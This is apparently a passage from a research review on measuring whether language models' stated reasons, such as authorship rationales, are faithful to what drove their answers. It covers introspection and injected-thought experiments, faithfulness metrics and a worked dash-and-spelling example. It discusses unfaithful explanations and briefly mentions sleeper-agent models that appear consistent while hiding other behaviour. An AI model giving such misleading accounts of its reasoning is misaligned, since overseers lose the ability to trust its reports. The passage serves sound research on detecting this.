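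They used a fast approximation of activation patching to estimate how much each part of an adapter contributed to each task. This gives a list of scores a for choosing and a list b for reporting, which they compared by cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

A value of 1 means the two tasks rely on the adapter's parts in the same proportions, and 0 means the patterns are unrelated. The average was 0.34 for the faithful adapters and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. In the faithful group, both tasks relied most on layer 38. In the unfaithful group, reporting also relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49.

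Because the scores are estimates, the researchers also switched on just the parts that mattered most for one task and checked how much of the other task came back. The faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same amount.

Nobody has to read the reports to calculate the similarity, so in principle the method would work on explanations that people can't check. At present it can distinguish faithful adapters from unfaithful ones as groups, but not individually. The faithful adapters' scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so a faithful adapter one standard deviation below its group's average would score about the same as a typical unfaithful one.

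The result is also confounded, because every faithful adapter used the later checkpoint and every unfaithful one used the earlier checkpoint, so the score might reflect some other difference between the checkpoints. The researchers therefore compared 100 characters within the 1,000-step model, which described some characters' preferences much better than others. Here the similarity barely predicted faithfulness (a correlation of 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.38). They call this "a sign of life", but it gives little support for using the score to judge any particular report.

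### What a reader of the prompt could have guessed

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that researchers have been too quick to credit models with knowledge of their own states. Their first requirement is privileged access, meaning that a correct report must depend on something inside the model that can't be recovered from the input alone. Otherwise the model may just be predicting its own behavior as an outside observer could.

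Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments in which a model is given sentences with labels derived from its own internal states and has to label new ones. In one experiment, the states came from reading sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". Llama 3.1 8B could learn to predict such labels, which the original researchers took as a sign that it could monitor its states. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the sentences' word embeddings, the fixed numbers that represent each word before the model does any processing. The classifiers predicted the labels as well as the model did, or better.

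In another version of the task, the labels still came from the model's states but no longer followed the meaning of the sentences. A model that could monitor its states might still have been able to do this, but Llama's accuracy fell almost to the level it would have reached by always giving the more common label.

Another experiment measured how strongly a model held on to a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt claimed the capital was Rome. The model then had to predict which of three levels its own score fell into. Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time about its belief in the true answer and 42% of the time about its belief in the false one. A classifier that saw only the words "France" and "Rome", with no sign of a conflict, got 57% and 50%. Singh and colleagues suspect that it relied on something as simple as how common the names are.

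#### Tampering with the model's thoughts

Morris and Plunkett thought one kind of experiment did rule out bypassing. In it, a researcher at Anthropic added a concept to Claude's internal state and asked whether it noticed an injected thought, which it sometimes did. The prompt was the same whether or not the concept was added, so the model couldn't have got the answer from it.

Singh and colleagues accept that this design meets their first requirement, but they doubt that the models were detecting the injection itself. They added a condition that left the model's state untouched and only told the model, in the prompt, that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injected thought in this condition too. Even when the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a third possible answer, the models couldn't distinguish a manipulated prompt from an injection,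 so they may only have noticed that something was odd.

This leads to a second requirement, that the report come from a representation of the model's own state as such. Singh and colleagues admit they have no direct test for this. But a faithful rationale doesn't need to meet this requirement, because someone reading why a model named a certain columnist only wants to know whether the cited cue drove the verdict.

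A faithful explanation doesn't strictly require privileged access, because a reason that another model could have guessed may still be true, as with the borrowed explanations that Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested.

#### Which designs get round the problem

| Design | Could the input alone supply the right report? | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Word rules with labelled examples in the prompt (Sherburn and colleagues) | Yes | Whether the model describes its own rule or solves the puzzle afresh |
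| Random weights trained into the model (Plunkett and colleagues) | No | Whether the report depends on the weights in use or on a separately learned fact |
| Random weights, with a look at the components involved (Atkinson and colleagues) | No | Whether any single report can be trusted |
| Overwritten neuron activations (Tang and colleagues) | No | Whether the method works for reasons, not just numbers |

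Singh and colleagues regard the experiment on GPT-4o as the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. But they add that an outsider who watched the model make enough choices could also estimate the weights, as the researchers did, so the model's access is privileged only compared with that of someone who sees a single prompt.

They also discuss an earlier study by Binder and colleagues, who trained models to predict their own behaviour and found that each did so better than another model could. This result also meets the first requirement, but a model could predict its behaviour by silently working out its answer and then describing it, and we would learn nothing about why it gave that answer.

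### From five weights to an author's style

These experiments give some reason to think that a model can describe a weighted combination of features it has learned. An authorship verdict may also be such a combination, but of far more features, each much weaker.

Suppose a writer has 40 small habits, each of which appears in 60% of her texts and in 40% of other people's, and that the habits are independent. A typical text of hers contains 24 of them and lacks 16. Each habit that is present multiplies the odds that she wrote the text by 1.5 (0.6 / 0.4), and each one that is missing divides them by 1.5. Starting from even odds, the odds that she wrote it are therefore 1.5⁸, or about 26 to 1.

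A rationale that cites three of the habits might describe them accurately, but those three alone give odds of only 3.4 to 1. Removing any one habit from the text lowers the total odds from 26 to 1 to about 11 to 1, which wouldn't change the verdict. A faithful rationale would have to explain that the verdict rests on dozens of small habits, slightly more of them for her than against, and few readers would find that convincing.

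The prompt also named the five attributes for Plunkett's and Atkinson's models, so they only had to supply numbers. A model identifying the author of an anonymous column has to come up with the features itself. ArticulateRules gives a rough idea of how much harder that can be, since GPT-4 always chose the right rule from two options but stated it unprompted only 72% of the time.

Some features may be impossible to put into words. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, had one model label texts according to a concept, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. A second model saw only the texts and labels and had to write instructions that would reproduce the labels. The researchers then checked how well labels made with those instructions agreed with the original labels on new texts. They did this for about 1,200 concepts and estimated how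 the results would change with larger models.

Concepts that depend on a local pattern, like the surprise ending, were conveyed well. Concepts that depend on the structure of a whole text, such as whether a story's world is coherent, may be conveyed once models improve. Others, such as "comic voice", probably won't be, even with examples. People agreed moderately or strongly on 76% of the concepts in this last group, so these concepts aren't meaningless.

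An author's style seems closer to a comic voice than to a surprise ending. If so, a model might reliably recognise Joyce Carol Oates's writing and still be unable to explain how. The comparison is loose, because Spangher and colleagues tested whether one model could work out another's concept from labels, not whether a model could explain its own verdicts.

An experiment could close some of this gap by planting a rule of style. Laubrock came close when he trained a model on news articles with the formal ones labeled "AI", but he didn't ask that model for reasons. An experimenter might invent two writers, give each of 20 habits a random weight, and generate texts in which the habits vary independently. After training a model to tell the writers apart, she could use its answers on new texts to estimate how much weight it gives each habit, then ask for its reasons without listing the habits.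 Starting with one habit and working up to 20 would show at what point the stated reasons stop matching the estimated weights.

Another advantage of invented writers is that nobody has written about their style, because their habits are newly generated at random. Critics have been describing Oates's prose for decades, and a model that has read them can repeat what they wrote whether or not it used any of it to reach its answer.

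## How reliable the methods are and how they compare

A test of faithfulness can itself be wrong. Checking whether it scores more faithful explanations higher requires pairs in which one explanation is certainly more faithful than the other. Planted rules could supply such pairs, and so could Atkinson and colleagues' two checkpoints, one of which described its preferences much better than the other. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) produced such pairs more easily by changing a single fact.

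### Same answer, different reasons

Suppose one copy of a model has been altered to treat Rihanna as a researcher, and another to treat her as a lawyer. If someone asks whether she is a singer, both copies should answer no. The explanation "No, she is a researcher" is faithful for the first copy but unfaithful for the second. A good test of faithfulness should therefore score "No, she is a researcher" above "No, she is a lawyer" for the first copy.

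Causal diagnosticity is the share of pairs, each with one faithful and one unfaithful explanation, in which a test scores the faithful explanation higher. Ties count as half, so random scoring gets 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava built pairs for four tasks.

| Task | Question | Fact given to first copy | Fact given to second copy | Both answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Is Rihanna a singer? | She is a researcher | She is a lawyer | No |
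| Analogy | Athens is to Greece like Paris is to Tonga or France? | The capital of France is Paris | The capital of France is Lyon | France |
| Object counting | How many of apple, dog and grape are fruit? | Apples are fruit, dogs are animals | Apples are animals, dogs are fruit | 2 |
| Multi-step reasoning | Does Baldwin have more children than Eastwood? | Baldwin has 3, Eastwood 7 | Baldwin has 4, Eastwood 7 | No |

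The main editing method was to put the new fact in the prompt. Some edits instead used MEMIT, which changes the model's weights. Most of the explanations were written to fit the edits, because a model's own explanation might not mention the changed fact.

Most of the tests examined are for reasoning that comes before the answer. These tests cut the reasoning short, add a mistake to it, reword it or replace it with dots. In the last test, called Filler Tokens, the answer should become less probable if it depends on the reasoning.

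The first version of the paper, from February 2025, reported that all the tests "often fail to surpass a random baseline". No test was significantly better than chance (0.5) on every task with both models. The rewording test came closest, beating chance in five of eight comparisons. No test beat chance on multi-step reasoning. The test that inserts random words and looks for them in the explanation scored 0.000 everywhere.

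Those zeros are weaker evidence against the tests than they seem, because the first version counted ties as failures. Suppose a pass-or-fail test gives both explanations the same mark in 97 pairs out of 100, scores the right one higher in two pairs, and scores the wrong one higher in one. It gets 0.02 under the old rule and 0.505 under the new one. Such a test barely separates right explanations from wrong ones, but it doesn't tend to favor the wrong ones. Tests that insert words are likely to produce ties, because the inserted words seldom change a model's answer.

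The published version, from November 2025, counts ties as half and drops the inserted-word test. It also reaches a milder conclusion, that the best test varies with the task and the model, although Filler Tokens is the most reliable overall. Tests that give a continuous score do better than pass-or-fail tests but can be sensitive to noise.

Zaman and Srivastava note that the results depend significantly on how changes in the answer's probability are scored. The first version counted any change, up or down, as a sign of faithfulness, while the published version counts only drops. In the first version, Filler Tokens scored 0.82 on fact-checking with Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.28 with Gemma 2 9B, so with Gemma it usually rated the unfaithful explanation higher.

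The ground truth is also imperfect. To check the edits, Zaman and Srivastava measured how likely each explanation was under the edited model, assuming the faithful one should be more likely. On the analogy task, it was more likely in under half of the pairs. This may be because a model that has just read that Lyon is the capital of France has still been trained on a great deal of text about Paris.

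None of these methods adequately tests what matters for authorship, which is whether the cue named in the rationale affected the verdict. Filler Tokens can show only whether the verdict depends on the written rationale. The inserted-word test is closer to what an authorship experiment needs, but it has no usable score. A better check would train one model to recognise an invented writer by her dashes and another to recognise her by her spelling, then have both identify her in texts with both habits. The explanation "it was the dashes" would be faithful from the first model but not from the second, and a test that can't distinguish the two cases isn't ready to be used on Claude.

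### Is it only self-consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank object that most tests compare a model's outputs with one another and never examine how the model produced them. When they ran the existing tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, the tests gave widely different results. This disagreement is easier to explain if the tests measure several kinds of consistency than if they all measure faithfulness well. *Towards Large Language Models with Self-Consistent Natural Language Explanations* (2025) adds that the standard measure of self-consistency does not meaningfully distinguish between explanations.

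Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure called CC-SHAP. It uses Shapley values to estimate how much each word of the input contributed to the answer and how much each contributed to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. They claim only that this, too, measures self-consistency. Its weakness is that it doesn't assess the text of the explanation, as Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath point out in *What LLMs Explain Is Not What They Believe*. Suppose a columnist's dashes led a model both to name her and to write "her dry wit gives her away". CC-SHAP would give that explanation a good score even though it doesn't mention the dashes.

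I think the best reply to the objection depends on what the rationale asserts.

The explanation "The spaced dashes decided it" implies that changing the dashes would change the verdict. Researchers can test this directly by closing up the spaces, without looking inside the model. They do need to look inside to test a claim about the model's steps, such as that it first ruled out all the American writers.

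The objection is strongest against checks that only compare two outputs for consistency, without changing anything. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) separates these checks from interventions. The model writes an intermediate structure, and a fixed rule determines which decision that structure implies. In an authorship task, the structure might be a checklist of writing habits with points for each. The first score is the share of cases where the model's decision matches its own checklist. The stricter score counts only the cases where the decision also matches the checklist after the experimenter alters it. A large gap between the two scores means that the model's decisions agreed with its checklists but didn't depend on them.

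*Self-CTRL* (2026) defends consistency as a goal in itself, arguing that a model's description of its behaviour is meaningful only if it predicts what the model does with concrete inputs. Consistency is enough for a user who wants to know how the model will judge the next column, but not if the model behaves differently outside the test. Parcalabescu and Frank mention "sleeper agents", models that appear consistent but hide something else.

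### Sufficient for which texts?

A sufficiency test keeps the cited cue and changes everything else, and there are many ways to make those changes. In June 2026, Nguyen and colleagues proved that the same explanation can be sufficient for one distribution of inputs and insufficient for another, unless the model gives the same output for every input that fits the explanation.

Suppose a model names a columnist as the author of a text and gives spaced dashes as the reason. In an American newspaper where nobody else uses them, the model names her for every column with spaced dashes, so the reason is sufficient. In a British newspaper where everyone uses them, the same model, giving the same reason, names her for 12 of every 100 such columns, so the reason is insufficient. The proof uses the same idea. If two texts fit an explanation but the model gives them different verdicts, the explanation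 is sufficient on a test set containing only the first text and insufficient on one containing both.

Nguyen and colleagues address this by letting the model supply the other inputs. The model answers a question and explains its answer. It then receives only the explanation and writes new inputs that could have led to that explanation. It answers those too, and the researchers compare the new answers with the original one. Their score, SCSuff, agreed with targeted perturbation tests where both applied. Explanations were generally insufficient, even though the model had chosen the inputs itself.

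The scores were only weakly related to model size. Kalyvas and colleagues found that larger models were clearly better at editing a text to reverse their own verdict. That is a different skill, because a model can find one change that would reverse its answer without being able to state everything the answer depends on.

Model-written inputs work poorly for authorship tasks. If a model writes new columns to fit "spaced dashes and dry wit", they may read like AI text, which may change the verdict. Real columns by all the candidate authors would be better. The theorem still allows researchers to measure sufficiency, but it means a score can't be interpreted unless they state which texts they used.

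### Unstable answers and strange inputs

In *From Plausible to Actionable* (July 2026), Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues made three arguments that existing tests are unsuitable for the explanations language models give of their own answers.

A model may answer the same question differently each time, but a rerun baseline accounts for this, as in the test that changed every year to 2026. Stable answers aren't a substitute for a test, though. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), on clinical decisions, lists consistency, accuracy and agreement between models as misleading signs of faithfulness.

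Second, trivial edits, such as removing a comma, can change a model's answer. In an authorship test, this sensitivity is partly evidence about whether the model's stated reasons are faithful. If removing a comma changes the verdict, the verdict depended on the comma, and a rationale that cites only the writer's wit leaves that out. But the comma may have mattered only because the model was almost undecided, so the test needs a control edit of the same size.

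Third, removing words can produce strange text, and a model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) had raised the first problem five years earlier. The second is less of a problem than it seems. Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that if a model names a columnist from memory whatever the experimenter removes, a rationale that cites her punctuation is wrong and should fail the test.

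The best evidence against their pessimism comes from the prediction tests by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, which mostly used real inputs and so avoided strange text. Models' own explanations improved predictions more than other models' explanations did, even when the other models were stronger. There is evidently some signal to measure, although an average gain doesn't show that any particular rationale is faithful.

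Herrewijnen and colleagues would rather judge explanations by whether they help people make decisions. But they write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", so their proposal still needs a test of faithfulness. They offer no experiments of their own.

### The three methods side by side

In the table, a false alarm means that a test fails a faithful rationale, and a miss means that it passes an unfaithful one.

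| | Perturbation | Counterfactual tests | Probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Does the verdict change without the cited cue? | Which changes alter the verdict, and does the rationale cite them? | Do the model's internal states contain the cue? |
| Access needed | Repeated queries | Many more queries, and ideally probabilities | The model's weights or internal states |
| Cause of a false alarm | Other cues are enough to keep the verdict | The edit also changes another cue, or the rationale describes the cue in unexpected words | The model stores the cue in a form the probe can't read |
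| Cause of a miss | The edit changes the verdict by making the text strange, or the rationale omits a cue nobody removed | Nobody edits the cue that mattered | The information is there but the model doesn't use it |
| Fitness for hidden-basis tasks | Good for checking a specific cue, if the experimenter also removes cues in groups | Best for finding omissions, but limited to cues someone thinks of | Weak alone, useful with an intervention |

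Counterfactual tests find cases where a model doesn't mention a hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that such an omission doesn't by itself prove that the model's reasoning is unfaithful, and they recommend using several kinds of test together.

### Testing "the spaced dashes decided it"

This example, with invented numbers, shows how the methods might work together. An open-weights model must attribute each of a set of unpublished columns to one of ten columnists. In 104 cases, it names the same woman and gives the spaced dashes as the deciding reason.

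The experimenter first checks that the dashes are there, and finds that four of the columns have no spaced dashes. Those four rationales are wrong, which leaves 100. She then checks whether the cue is valid. Spaced dashes appear in 80% of this writer's columns and 30% of each other writer's. If all ten writers are equally likely initially, the dashes alone make this writer only 23% likely to be the author (80 / (80 + 9 × 30)). The cue is valid but weak. A model could rely on it alone, but that would be bad reasoning.

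The edits come next, followed by changes to the model's internal states. To make those changes, the experimenter trains a probe to detect spaced dashes, then deletes the direction the probe uses.

| Change | Verdicts changed, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None (rerun) | 4 |
| Control edit: extra space after full stops | 5 |
| Spaces around dashes closed up | 6 |
| British spelling Americanised | 9 |
| Dashes closed up and spelling Americanised | 41 |
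| Names and topic words masked | 48 |
| Same number of other words masked | 11 |
| Random direction deleted inside the model | 5 |
| "Dash" direction deleted inside the model | 30 |
| "Dash" direction deleted, dashes already closed up | 31 |

Two of the methods give conflicting results. Closing up the spaces made almost no difference, which suggests that the rationales are false, but deleting the dash direction changed 30 verdicts, which suggests that many of the rationales are true.

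Once the spelling was American, closing up the dashes changed about 32 more verdicts, an effect that only the combined edit revealed. The dashes and the spelling were therefore substitutes for each other.

But this doesn't explain the internal result. If the deletion had removed only the dashes, the spelling should have preserved the verdict, as it did when the experimenter closed up the spaces. In the last row, the deletion has the same effect on columns with no spaced dashes, so the direction must also represent something else, perhaps British style in general. The internal test therefore doesn't confirm the rationale.

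The experimenter can conclude that the dashes were part of the basis for about a third of these verdicts, as one of two interchangeable cues. She has no good evidence that they decided any verdict on their own. The rationales also omit the spelling and the topic, and masking the topic had the largest effect, so "The spaced dashes decided it" is at best partly true.

With a closed model such as Claude, she would have had to stop before the last three rows, but in this case she would have reached the same conclusion. Internal results also depend on how the experimenter makes the deletion. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, a post on LessWrong, identifies six ways such experiments vary and shows on three published examples that the scores are highly sensitive to these differences. It would be worth repeating the deletion with a different method before relying on the result.

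### Building the explanation into the system

Another approach is to build a system whose reasons are part of its calculation. *Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification* (Zeng, Alipoormolabashi et al., 2025) does this for authorship verification, the task of deciding whether two texts have the same author.

Their system starts with Gram2vec, a program that measures over 600 features of a text, such as how often it uses commas, passives or the word "when". Comparing the two lists of features gives a similarity s between −1 and 1. On its own this isn't very accurate, so a neural network estimates the error, called the residual r, and the system adds it:

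final score = s + r.

The system answers "same author" if the final score is above a chosen threshold. The table shows the AUC, which is the chance that a same-author pair scores higher than a different-author pair, using a neural network designed for authorship.

| Texts | Gram2vec alone | Neural network alone | Combined system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
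| Fan fiction | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Russian comments (Pikabu) | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

So the combined system costs little accuracy, and part of every score comes from features that anyone can count. To express how large that part is, Zeng and colleagues define an interpretability confidence. For a "same author" verdict, it is

(1 + s) / (1 + s + |r|),

and for "different authors", 1 − s replaces 1 + s. The average on Reddit was 0.65.

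One example in the paper shows why this figure should be treated with caution. For two passages of fan fiction by the same person, s was 0.20 and the threshold was 0.5, so Gram2vec alone would have produced the verdict "different authors". The network added 0.82, which correctly reversed the verdict. The interpretability confidence was still 0.59, and the explanation listed features the passages share, including frequent passives and a lack of commas. Those features did raise the score, but the verdict depended on the network's contribution, which comes with no explanation.

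The formula credits the countable features even when they provide no evidence. If s is 0 and the network adds 0.6, the system outputs "same author" with an interpretability confidence of about 0.63, close to the Reddit average.

The short list of features is also a summary. The similarity, s, depends on all 600 features, and the system chooses the five to display with a different formula from the one that calculates s. Zeng and colleagues leave open how many features to show and how to present them. A juror may not know how to interpret an unusual rate of prepositions followed by punctuation, though a forensic linguist will.
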